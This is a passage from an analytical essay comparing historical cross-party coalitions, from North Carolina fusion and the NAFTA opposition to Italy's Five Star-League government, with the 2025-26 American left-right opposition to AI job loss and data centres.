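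Southern politicians saw the same unions as a threat, especially once wartime industry reached the South. Lyndon Johnson, then a Texas congressman, voted for the minimum wage in 1938 but also for the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, in 1947, according to *Why the 'solid South' of midcentury US politics was not so solid* (2018). Southern votes helped override President Truman's veto of the act. In 1948 some southern Democrats ran their own presidential candidate, who won four states. In 1964 Johnson, by then president, signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republican candidate carried five Deep South states that November.

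The coalition had by then won most presidential elections for thirty years, so it counts as lasting. But it survived by postponing its main quarrel, which it could do only while the people who suffered from the delay were weak. When Black voters and their unions became strong enough to insist on civil rights, the party had to choose. A coalition of displaced workers that avoided immigration or abortion might also last for years, until one group became strong enough to raise the subject.

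### Programmes that create their own supporters

The New Deal's pensions outlived the coalition that passed them. Political scientists explain this by *policy feedback*, in which a programme creates a group that defends it. Policies can also have the opposite effect. A review by Campbell (2012) cites research on how a corrupt pension system for Civil War veterans obstructed later reforms.

The pensioners' lobby began before Social Security existed. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed paying $200 a month to Americans over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. A 2% tax on transactions would fund the payments, and the retirements were supposed to free jobs for younger people. Economists and the Roosevelt administration thought the plan unworkable, but it inspired 8,000 Townsend Clubs with as many as two million members, according to UC Irvine's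 *The Townsend Plan* (2024). By the late 1930s more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus.

The Social Security Act did not satisfy the movement. Social Welfare History Project's *Townsend, Dr. Francis* says its support peaked in the months after the act, which offered older people far less than $200. Townsend then helped to found the Union Party with several right-wing populists, and the party's presidential candidate won about 2% of the vote in 1936. Most of the two million people who had joined clubs for higher pensions would not leave their party for the cause.

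Even so, History News Network credits the clubs with creating the "senior citizen" as a political category. Some of Social Security's supporters had organised before it paid any monthly pensions, which makes it harder to argue that the programme created its own support from nothing.

Campbell nevertheless argues that older Americans became politically active mainly because of the programme itself. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, she points out that they were once the least politically active age group. Pensions then gave them an income and free time, a personal interest in government decisions, and an identity that parties and lobbies could appeal to. By the early 1980s they were more active than younger people. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts in 1981, they sent Congress a surge of letters, and it soon dropped the proposals.

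The strongest support for her argument comes from differences among pensioners. Richer people usually take part in politics more, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to contact an official about their Social Security payments. They also had more to lose, since the poorest fifth of older people received 82% of their income from the programme and the richest fifth only 18%.

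That result comes from a 1990 survey with only 235 older respondents, few of whom had contacted anyone. Some of those few may have been complaining about a late cheque rather than defending the programme. A single survey also cannot show why older people became more active over several decades, during which their health and education improved too.

Ternullo's *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* gives better evidence of cause and effect. It examines Old-Age Assistance, the means-tested payments that states ran with federal money in the 1930s. Some states raised payments much more than others, so Ternullo compared how turnout changed between 1932 and 1940 in counties with many and few older people, in generous and less generous states. An average increase in payments raised turnout in the older counties by 0.93 percentage points. Giving payments to more people had no such effect, so the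 size of the payments seems to have mattered more than the number of recipients.

The higher turnout did not help Roosevelt. In Republican-leaning counties with many older people, the more generous payments lost him votes, apparently because they helped more elderly Republicans vote. This suggests that a programme for displaced workers may not make them loyal to the party that enacts it. The finding is more encouraging for a cross-ideological coalition, because Republican and Democratic pensioners can defend the same payments without agreeing on anything else, and each party then has to worry about its own supporters.

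A programme can therefore turn a loose or temporary alliance into a lasting one, and perhaps create one where little existed before. This could let displaced workers get around part of the sixth premise. Their coalition might need to last only long enough to pass a law, which could happen if a wave of layoffs united voters for two years. The payments would then give people a reason to defend the law.

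But unemployment insurance, which the Social Security Act also set up, has not had this effect. Its recipients have never formed a lobby comparable to AARP, the organisation to which about half of older Americans belonged when Campbell wrote. Someone who retires at 65 may draw a pension for twenty years, whereas most people leave unemployment insurance within months. Payments to displaced workers would probably create a lasting political group only if they continued for years, or if people kept receiving them after finding worse-paid work.

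### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the workers in both coalitions still had jobs. Mill workers wanted shorter hours from employers who needed their labor, and car workers won union recognition in 1937 by occupying General Motors' factories. People whom AI has replaced cannot pressure employers in this way. In the United States in the 1930s, the national alliance of the unemployed lasted about five years, while several of the CIO's unions still exist today.

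The Ten Hours movement also had powerful allies who did not depend on the mills. A landowner could vote for a shorter factory day without losing any rent. Similar allies against AI may be harder to find, because banks, hospitals, law firms and government departments all buy AI software and hope to save money with it. These buyers might be more willing to support a tax on a few AI companies than a ban on replacing staff.

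Pensioners are the closest match to displaced workers in one respect, since they gained political power without being able to strike. But nearly everyone hopes to grow old, and most people have parents who already are, so younger workers have their own reasons to protect pensions. An electrician who thinks AI will never do his job has less reason to help pay to replace a translator's lost income, unless the translator is in his family.

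## Coalitions that broke: North Carolina, NAFTA and Italy

The Ten Hours movement and the New Deal coalition survived quarrels that could have ended them. Other alliances between political opponents broke up, including some that won elections. In North Carolina in the 1890s, white farmers and Black voters won control of the state government together, until their opponents drove them out with violence and then restricted who could vote. The Americans who campaigned together against NAFTA in 1993 went separate ways once Congress approved it. In Italy, two populist parties governed together from 2018 until one grew enough to think it no longer needed the other.

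### White farmers and Black voters in North Carolina

Democrats had run North Carolina since the 1870s. Years of debt and depression turned many small white farmers against them, and in 1892 some of these farmers founded a state branch of the People's Party, or Populists. The party wanted public ownership of the railways, a larger money supply and a 6% limit on interest rates. It won about 17% of that year's vote, according to NCpedia's *Populist Party*. The Democrats won with less than half the vote, so the Populists and the Republicans could defeat them by combining.

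The two parties disagreed about a great deal. Republican voters were mostly Black people in the east of the state and white people in the mountains who had opposed the Confederacy, while most Populists were former Democrats who believed in white supremacy. According to NCpedia's *Fusion Republicans and Populists*, Republicans tended to support the gold standard and the private national banks, while the Populists wanted paper money and government control of its supply.

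But both parties thought that Democratic officials stuffed ballot boxes and miscounted votes. In 1894 they divided the nominations between them instead of running against each other, an arrangement their opponents called "fusion". Voters elected 60 Populists, 56 Republicans and 54 Democrats to the legislature.

Each partner gained from the coalition. In 1895 the new legislature capped interest on certain contracts at 6%, which helped farmers in debt. It also made voting easier for Black and illiterate people, raised taxes for schools, and let several eastern counties elect local officials whom the state had previously appointed. The election law added more than 80,000 registered voters, according to PBA's *The Coalition That Challenged White Supremacy in the Old South*, and an estimated 87% of Black voters turned out in 1896, when the state elected a Republican governor, Daniel Russell.

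The alliance also survived a presidential election in which the Populists supported the Democrat, William Jennings Bryan, and the Republicans supported William McKinley. NCpedia's *Silver Fusion* describes how North Carolina's Populists agreed on a joint list of presidential electors with the Democrats while still cooperating with the Republicans to keep the Democrats out of the state government. Since the partners ran together again in 1898, fusion just about meets the standard for a lasting coalition.

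By then the coalition was already weak. The partners had passed the election and local government reforms that had brought them together. In the 1897 legislature, the Populists split into camps for and against the Republicans. The next year, according to UNC Libraries, Populist leaders offered the Democrats an alliance and returned to the Republicans only when the Democrats refused.

### The white supremacy campaign and the Wilmington coup

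The Democrats' chairman, Furnifold Simmons, built the party's 1898 campaign around the claim that only white men were fit to hold office. Governor Russell had appointed many Black officials, which gave Simmons a target. In August a Black newspaper in Wilmington, the *Daily Record*, published an editorial suggesting that some alleged rapes of white women by Black men were consensual relationships. Democratic papers across the state reprinted it, some of them in almost every issue until the election.

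Instead of defending their partners, the Populists' newspapers attacked the Democrats for appointing Black officials themselves, and argued that the Populists were the true "white man's party". Meanwhile, armed Democrats known as Red Shirts rode through Black neighbourhoods to frighten people away from the polls, and also assaulted Populists. The Democrats won back the legislature on 8 November.

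Two days later a white mob, which grew to perhaps 2,000 people, attacked the *Daily Record*'s office in Wilmington, and a fire destroyed its top floor. Violence spread through the city. The mob's leaders forced the Republican mayor and the city council to resign, and Alfred Waddell, one of the leaders, became mayor. A state commission later estimated that the attackers killed as many as 60 people, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *1898 Wilmington Coup*. All the reported victims were Black.

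To make their victory permanent, the Democrats then proposed an amendment to the state constitution that required voters to pay a poll tax and pass a literacy test. Men who could have voted before 1867, and their descendants, could skip the literacy test if they registered by 1908, which protected illiterate white men for a few years but almost no Black men. The amendment passed on 2 August 1900 by 182,217 votes to 128,285. By 1902, according to NCpedia, hardly any Black people voted and white turnout had also fallen sharply. The state's Populist organisation collapsed.

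The official result may not reflect what people wanted. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States*, studied county returns from thirteen referendums on restricting the vote, including North Carolina's. The measures did best in the counties with the largest Black populations, which is hard to explain if people voted freely. Suppose that 80% of a county's potential voters were Black, that none of them supported the measure, and that white people were twice as likely to vote. Even if every white voter supported the measure, it would get only a third of the vote. Gray and Jenkins found signs of manipulation in some of the referendums but not others.

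They also found that poor white Populists and Black voters formed no meaningful coalition against these measures. In Georgia, reformers with links to the Populists campaigned for disfranchisement. They claimed that conservative Democrats stayed in power by buying Black votes, and that white reformers would have a fairer chance without Black voters. Black voter registration there fell from 28.3% in 1904 to 4.3% in 1910.

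Similar measures failed in some places where more of their opponents could still vote. Maryland's voters rejected three of them between 1905 and 1911. In Oklahoma, Republicans and Socialists campaigned together against a literacy test in 1916 and defeated it by 133,140 votes to 90,605. A cross-ideological alliance could therefore defend voting rights, but it had to act before its supporters lost them.

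It is unclear whether fusion in North Carolina would have ended without the violence. Its members were running out of things to agree on, and its leaders had just tried to join the other side. But the Democrats would have had little reason to use violence if they had expected the coalition to collapse by itself. Thurtell (2026), in *Short of a revolution*, argues that race was not the Democrats' only motive, and that wealthy white men also wanted a social order that suited their class. On this view, racial appeals also served to break up an economic threat. I think internal disputes had weakened the coalition by 1898, and violence and disfranchisement then prevented anyone from rebuilding it.

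### How the Democrats absorbed the Populists

Bryan's candidacy also ended the Populists as a serious national party. In July 1896 the Democrats adopted the Populists' most popular demand, the free coinage of silver, and nominated Bryan to campaign for it. Under the gold standard, the supply of money had not kept up with the economy, and prices had fallen. Free coinage meant that the government would turn all the silver people brought to it into coins, which would increase the money supply and probably raise prices. A farmer who owed $500 had to sell 10,000 pounds of cotton at 5 cents a pound to repay it, but would need to sell only 5,000 pounds at 10 cents.

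The Populists met later that month with two bad options. If they ran their own candidate, they would divide the silver vote and probably help elect McKinley, who supported gold. If they nominated Bryan, they would have little reason to exist as a separate party. Butler, in *Keynote Address at the Populist National Convention*, accused the Democrats of "stealing the People's Party platform" and said the convention must not become a "Democratic annex". Yet he wanted to nominate Bryan, and the convention did.

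Some delegates, called "mid-roaders" because they wanted to stay between the major parties, feared that the Populists would lose the rest of their programme. They persuaded the convention to nominate a Populist, Thomas Watson, for vice-president instead of the Democrats' candidate, Arthur Sewall, a shipbuilder whom most Populists considered hostile to labour. Watson expected Sewall to withdraw and, according to HarpWeek, refused to campaign for Bryan when Sewall stayed on the ballot. The two parties therefore backed Bryan with different running mates. McKinley beat Bryan by 271 electoral votes to 176.

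Butler had predicted that if the Populists disappeared, the Democrats would abandon their new platform and Bryan would have no chance of another nomination. He was wrong about Bryan, whom the Democrats nominated again in 1900 and 1908 as the Populist Party faded away. Some of the Populists' proposals also survived the party's absorption. The Nation's *In Defense of Fusion Voting* lists the direct election of senators and a graduated income tax among those that became law a generation later.

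A party of displaced workers would face the same dilemma if a major party promised those workers an income. It could partly avoid this by nominating the major party's candidate on its own ballot line. Its supporters' votes would then be counted separately, and it could threaten to nominate someone else next time. The Populists often did this, but after 1896 Republicans changed state election rules to prevent it, and most states still forbid a candidate to appear on the ballot for two parties.

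### The campaign against NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA, was a plan to remove most trade barriers among the United States, Canada and Mexico over fifteen years. President George Bush's government negotiated it, and Bill Clinton, who succeeded him in 1993, asked Congress to approve it.

American unions led the opposition to NAFTA. *Contesting Globalization* (Shoch, 2000) explains that they worried less about imports than about investment, because the agreement would make it easier for manufacturers to move to Mexico, where wages were much lower, or to demand concessions from American workers by threatening to move. The unions' allies included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, some environmentalists, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan, and the billionaire Ross Perot, who had won 19% of the vote in the 1992 presidential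 election. Journalists called the coalition an "unholy alliance".

These people opposed the agreement for different reasons. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in a column at the time that Buchanan objected to foreign involvement and international bureaucracy, and Nader to the power it gave multinational companies. Organisers made use of these different objections. The Texas Observer (1993) quoted one as saying that you could open the text of a trade agreement and tell people "here's where they're going to get you and you and you".

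The Texas Observer also reported that leaders of liberal groups had dinner every few weeks with conservatives, including representatives of a textile magnate and of an anti-immigration organisation, but did little more than "swap information". Cooperation went further among ordinary supporters. When the Citizens Trade Campaign, a mostly left-wing coalition, gave Perot's followers a hotline number, their calls blocked the switchboards of Congress and the White House within days.

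The House of Representatives approved NAFTA on 17 November 1993 by 234 votes to 200, and the Senate soon followed by 61 to 38. If seventeen of its supporters in the House had switched sides, the agreement would have failed. But the opposition in Congress was less balanced than its list of leaders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Passes NAFTA, 234-200* (1993), 156 Democrats, 43 Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders, voted against the agreement.

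Clinton won over some members of Congress with promises such as protection for citrus growers and makers of home appliances. The opposition could not easily make such offers because it had no president to deliver them and its members did not agree on an alternative trade policy to promise.

### Why the opponents of NAFTA had no alternative

The negotiations over workers' rights show how difficult it would have been to write a common programme. In May 1993 Clinton's government proposed independent commissions that could make each country enforce its own labour and environmental laws. Unions hoped this would give companies less reason to move to Mexico. Businesses, congressional Republicans and the Mexican and Canadian governments objected, and in August Clinton settled for much weaker rules. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, then formally opposed the agreement.

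The stronger commissions might have satisfied some unions, but Buchanan would have seen them as one more international body with power over Americans. Clinton's retreat may have helped keep the unholy alliance together, because its members never had to choose between a better NAFTA and no NAFTA.

NAFTA's opponents also disagreed about how to treat Mexicans. Ron Carey, the Teamsters' president, promised after the vote to support independent unions in Mexico, while other opponents treated Mexicans mainly as competitors. *Those Giant Sucking Sounds*, an article from the American left in the Marxists Internet Archive, called the unions' own campaign a mixture of "progressive social unionism and reactionary nativism". Perot and Buchanan had been on the same side as the unions only weeks earlier, but the labour historian Jeremy Brecher wrote after the defeat that workers needed a movement that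 offered an alternative to the two men, according to The Nation's *November 17, 1993*.

The alliance left no common organisation, and the next presidential election divided it further. In 1996 the AFL-CIO supported Clinton despite his support for NAFTA. Perot ran for the new Reform Party and won 8.4% of the vote, Nader ran for the Greens and won 0.7%, and Buchanan sought the Republican nomination and lost. The alliance was not a lasting coalition if lasting means surviving a national election.

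Even so, members of Congress who disagreed about nearly everything else voted against the same trade bills. In 1997 Clinton asked for "fast-track" authority, under which Congress must vote on a trade agreement quickly and cannot amend it. Opponents blocked him, and in 1998 they defeated a Republican proposal for the same authority. Shoch calls the 1997 result the first rejection of a proposal to liberalise trade since the Second World War. He attributes it mainly to unions, which had become better at mobilising their members and more important to Democrats as donors. Growing doubts among Republicans helped. A negative coalition can therefore win without a lasting organisation, as long as the decision comes up again and at least one partner has its own organisation.

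Both parties eventually took up parts of the case against NAFTA. While seeking the Democratic nomination in 2016, Sanders campaigned against the agreement as a gift to corporations. Donald Trump called it "the worst trade deal maybe ever signed anywhere", which Scruby quotes alongside Nader's 1993 attack on an "unprecedented corporate power grab". As president, Trump negotiated a replacement, and House Democrats insisted on stronger enforcement of labour rights before they would pass it. The AFL-CIO endorsed the result, and the House approved it in December 2019 by 385 votes to 41.

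The dinners of 1993 deserve little credit for this. Chinese imports had since done more to change opinion about trade, and Trump linked trade to immigration in a way that most unions disliked. But the sequence suggests that if opponents of AI job loss never form a coalition, each party could adopt the part of their case that suits it, and workers might get some of what they wanted, but 25 years late.

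### The Five Star Movement and the League in Italy

The two Italian parties did have a programme. In the election of 4 March 2018, the Five Star Movement won 32.7% of the vote and the League 17.4%. A comedian and an internet entrepreneur had founded Five Star in 2009. It rejected the labels of left and right and was strongest in the poorer south. The League was a radical-right party that had begun as a movement for northern autonomy. Both attacked the established parties and the European Union's limits on government borrowing, but they had campaigned against each other.

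They wrote down what each would get in a "contract for the government of change", which members of both parties approved in separate votes. Five Star's main gain was a "citizens' income", a means-tested payment of up to €780 a month for a single person with no other income. Recipients had to look for work, so it was not a basic income. The League's main economic demand was earlier retirement. A scheme called Quota 100 let people draw a pension at 62, five years before the normal age, if they had paid contributions for 38 years. Ministers argued that retirements would open jobs for the young, much as Townsend had in the 1930s. The contract also promised lower taxes and a hard line on immigration.

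This was a trade between two groups of insecure people, neither of which had to want the other's benefit. Unemployed southerners gained most from the citizens' income, while Quota 100 was more useful to northern factory workers with long, unbroken careers. The government took office on 1 June 2018 under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who belonged to neither party. It enacted both measures in January 2019, with each partner voting for the other's law, as in the New Deal.

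But the League's leader, Matteo Salvini, was now interior minister and could act on immigration much faster than Five Star could set up its new benefit, the citizens' income. Within two weeks he refused to let the *Aquarius*, a rescue ship carrying more than 600 migrants, dock in Italy. The decision cost the government almost nothing and led the news across Europe. The citizens' income needed a budget, a long argument with the European Commission over borrowing, and a system for processing applications. The first payments arrived in April 2019, ten months after the government took office.

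Five Star also had to defend actions that many of its supporters disliked. When prosecutors wanted to try Salvini for keeping migrants on board a coastguard ship, the movement asked its members how its senators should vote. About 59% chose to protect him from trial. The vote saved the government, but it also made public that two in five participating members disagreed.

In the European Parliament election of May 2019, the League won 34.3% and Five Star won 17.1%, almost the reverse of their shares in 2018. Their combined share rose slightly, from 50.1% to 51.4%. Turnout was much lower in 2019, so many of Five Star's voters probably stayed at home rather than switching to the League.

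The exchange gave Salvini a reason to leave. His party still had only about a fifth of the seats in the lower house, because Italy had not held a parliamentary election since 2018. With 34% of the vote in a new election, he could expect far more seats, and perhaps the premiership. On 7 August 2019 the Senate voted on a Five Star motion against a high-speed railway between Turin and Lyon. Five Star had opposed the line for years, but the League supported it and voted with the opposition to defeat the motion. The next day, just over fourteen months after the government took office, Salvini announced that the coalition was finished and demanded an election.

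Salvini did not get an early election. Conte resigned on 20 August, but Five Star still had the most seats in parliament and formed a new government with the centre-left Democratic Party on 5 September. The two populist parties governed together again from 2021 to 2022, as part of Mario Draghi's broad emergency government, but the policies in their original bargain did not last. Quota 100 expired at the end of 2021, and a right-wing government that included the League replaced the citizens' income with a narrower benefit in 2024.

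The timing suggests that the League left the government because it stood to gain from leaving. It had put up with disagreements about the railway for more than a year, and it left after an election had shown how much it could gain. The railway or some other dispute might have ended the government anyway, since Italian coalitions rarely last a full term and this one had little money for its promises.

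### Which failures displaced workers could avoid

A detailed programme would have helped the opponents of NAFTA, but the Italian coalition had one and still broke up. Its parties were competing for votes, so one party's popularity threatened the other even when both kept their agreement. An organisation that ran no candidates would face less of this rivalry. The Short Time Committees, for example, could welcome it when a Tory or a radical gained support by backing the ten-hour day. A coalition of displaced workers might do better as a membership organisation that both parties courted than as an agreement between parties, although politicians could ignore it more easily between elections.

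One coalition partner may also get what it wants sooner than the other. If one wants income support and the other wants restrictions on immigration or AI companies, a minister can announce the restrictions in a week, while the payments may take a year. The partner who wanted payments would have to trust the other for longer. It could ask for the payments first, or refuse to vote for the restrictions until both measures were ready.

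Absorption by a major party is the least harmful of these failures if the members care mainly about policy. Displaced workers who won income payments through the Democrats or the Republicans might not miss their old alliance. But they would depend on that party winning elections, and the other party's supporters might come to oppose the payments because of who introduced them.

No programme or voting arrangement could have protected Black North Carolinians from armed men and a government that refused to stop them. Federal law protects the vote much better today than it did in 1898, so an exact repeat is unlikely. But a modern coalition seems more likely to repeat the Populists' reaction. When Democrats attacked the Populists' partners, the Populists tried to prove that they shared the Democrats' prejudice. A campaign of displaced workers could face similar pressure if opponents accused it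 of helping immigrants, and it would be in trouble if its conservative members replied that they wanted benefits only for the native-born.

None of these coalitions arose mainly from automation. North Carolina's farmers were struggling with debt and low crop prices, American unions feared the relocation of factories, and Italian voters were angry about a stagnant economy, austerity and immigration. The cases are still relevant to AI because race and immigration could have divided people whatever the cause of their hardship. They are a poorer guide to how long a shared grievance over AI would last. After 1896, new gold discoveries expanded the money supply and farm prices recovered, which removed much of the case for free silver. Workers whose occupations had disappeared for good could not expect a similar recovery, so they would have more reason to form another coalition if the first one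 failed.

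## The American opposition to AI as a test case

In 2025 and 2026, American opponents of AI from the left and the right signed a joint declaration, shared a stage and voted together against data centres. No other campaign has come closer to the coalition that displaced workers would need. But the opposition has been much better at achieving agreement in polls, an alliance of leaders and majorities on local ballots than at forming a voting bloc, which is harder.

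### The Pro-Human Assembly

The alliance of leaders began at a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. About 90 people came without knowing who else would be there. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), they included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and prominent supporters of Donald Trump.

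In March the institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 people have signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It warns of a "race to replace" people, first in creative and caring roles and then in most jobs. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists five themes in the declaration, which also include concentrated power, personal liberty and companies' responsibility for harm. A pastor who worries about chatbots and a union official who worries about layoffs can therefore both sign it.

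To show public support, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI (*New Poll*, 2026). More than eight in ten supported human oversight. Few people would choose the opposite, so the poll is little evidence of which laws voters would accept.

On 15 September the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) listed Hollywood actors, religious leaders and bereaved parents among those due to attend. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked the power of technology billionaires. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that beyond this they wanted different things.

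Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. He also challenged AI companies' leaders to stop funding super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that oppose candidates who favour regulation. Bannon wanted the United States to cut China off from American chips and every other part of the AI industry before turning to rules at home. People who want to isolate China are unlikely to welcome a treaty that depends on its cooperation, even though a president could in theory use a chip ban to push China towards one.

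Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to pass laws, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order from Trump (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

### What the unions wanted

Several union leaders spoke at the Assembly, including Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, and Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers. Weingarten had adopted much of the institute's language about catastrophic risk. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI were no longer science fiction.

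Shuler has focused on the workplace. In Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*, she objects to employers who watch workers, take their data without consent or "fire us by app". The AFL-CIO's technology institute has also helped produce a series of policy proposals, one of which calls for stronger unemployment insurance, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. Unlike a treaty or a ban on chip exports, this would give money to people who had already lost their jobs.

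Unions don't always support their political allies' proposals. Some politicians on the left and the right have suggested that AI companies give shares to the government, which would distribute the returns to the public. Shuler told Semafor that this was not the federation's vision of how to help working people. A proposal can therefore attract support from both left and right without the backing of the main organisation of workers.

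Unions also disagree among themselves about data centres. Sanders wants to suspend their construction, and at an event in April he and several union leaders warned that AI could displace both manual and office workers (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). But construction unions are already benefiting from the building boom (Hsu and Martin, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). A moratorium on data centres could itself put electricians out of work.

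### The objection to sharing a platform

Some socialists thought Sanders and the unions should not have appeared with Bannon. *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, argued that they were legitimising the far right and diverting popular anger from its proper targets. It pointed out that another speaker, Amy Kremer, ran a group whose predecessor had organised Trump's rally on 6 January 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who also spoke, had promised to deport immigrants by "planes, trains or starships".

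The site represents a small part of the left, and nothing suggests that most of Sanders's supporters agree with it. Sanders and Bannon also made no joint commitments beyond AI. But the objection is a serious one for the unions, because many of their members are immigrants, who may not accept that a common position on AI outweighs a promise to deport people like them. The Populists of North Carolina faced a similar choice when their opponents attacked their Black partners.

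The article also accused the Assembly of depending on the kind of fortune it denounced. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Donor money solves part of the problem that defeated the unemployed groups of the 1930s, whose members could hardly afford dues. But it also allows the alliance to exist without any displaced workers and leaves those workers little control over its demands.

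### What the two sides have done in Congress

The most successful cross-party action in Congress was a vote to block a ban on enforcing state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing a revised version of the ban, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Senators who wanted strict national rules could vote with others who only wanted to protect their own states' laws. The dispute continued in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

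In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require the Department of Labor to publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI. It would not pay anyone or prevent layoffs, which is probably part of why the two senators could agree on it.

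The figures could still help a coalition form by showing rejected applicants which industries had cut hiring because of AI. But they would be only as accurate as employers' explanations. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns in 2026, thought it would be difficult to tell when automation had caused a layoff (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The more ambitious proposal came from the left alone. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the bill would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported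 that it was unclear how much support the plan would attract. In November, Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI.

The bill's main purpose is to stop AI from escaping human control, though a pause would also delay some job losses. Sanders therefore has a reason to work with people who care little about employment. A conservative who fears human extinction may support the bill but oppose paying benefits to laid-off programmers.

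The Republican leadership has resisted broad restrictions. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies should be responsible for policing safety. He was willing to address electricity prices, though. On the day of the Assembly, the House was due to consider the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to shield households from price rises caused by data centres.

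### The local votes of November 2026

Voters could act more directly on data centres, through local ballot measures. Mills reports that in the midterm elections of 3 November, the side against development won 40 of 41 such measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large projects in general. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) uses a broader count of 47 measures in ten states, of which the same side won 46.

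Most of the results were lopsided. Across Lundry's 47 measures, 73% of about 260,000 votes went to the side that favoured restrictions. That side won 88% in Morgan County, a rural Republican county in Illinois, and 83% in Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles, where officials were still counting. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

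These places were not a random sample of the country, since in some of them residents had campaigned to put the question on the ballot because they already opposed a particular project. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to challenge four city council decisions and overturned all four with about 80% of the vote. The 260,000 votes are also less than 0.3% of those cast in the previous midterms.

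Support was also higher when voters could reject something specific than when they had to approve a general procedure for making decisions. The restrictive side averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centres, but only 51% on process rules that never mentioned data centres, such as public votes on large developments.

### How a major factor can decide so few votes

The national network exit polls found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. More than half of all voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said only 1% of voters in its survey named AI as what drove their vote.

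These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions, as the figures from Lundry and Mills show.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
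| TrueDot, yes-or-no question first | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 33% |
| TrueDot, list of 15 issues | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

People can name several major factors in their vote, but only one most important issue. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter chose nearly four of the five issues. For most of the 56%, AI and data centres were therefore one concern among several.

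The TrueDot results show how much the wording matters. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all. Giving people an easy way to say no reduced the share who said they had been influenced by 24 percentage points. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in making the issue look small, but an NBC poll before the election also found that only 3% of respondents called data centres the country's most important issue.

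### Whether data centres changed how people voted

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats and that this opposition helped the party. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. A Republican candidate could therefore disappoint these voters on data centres without losing many of their votes.

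Most opponents may have voted Democratic because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, rather than because the issue won the party any votes. Suppose that 40% of voters are Democrats, 35% are Republicans and 25% are independents. If each group opposes a local data centre at the rate in the exit poll, 76% of all voters oppose one, the same as the actual result. If the issue changes nobody's vote, with partisans all supporting their own party and independents dividing evenly, Democrats would still win about 59% of the opponents and only 33% of everyone else.

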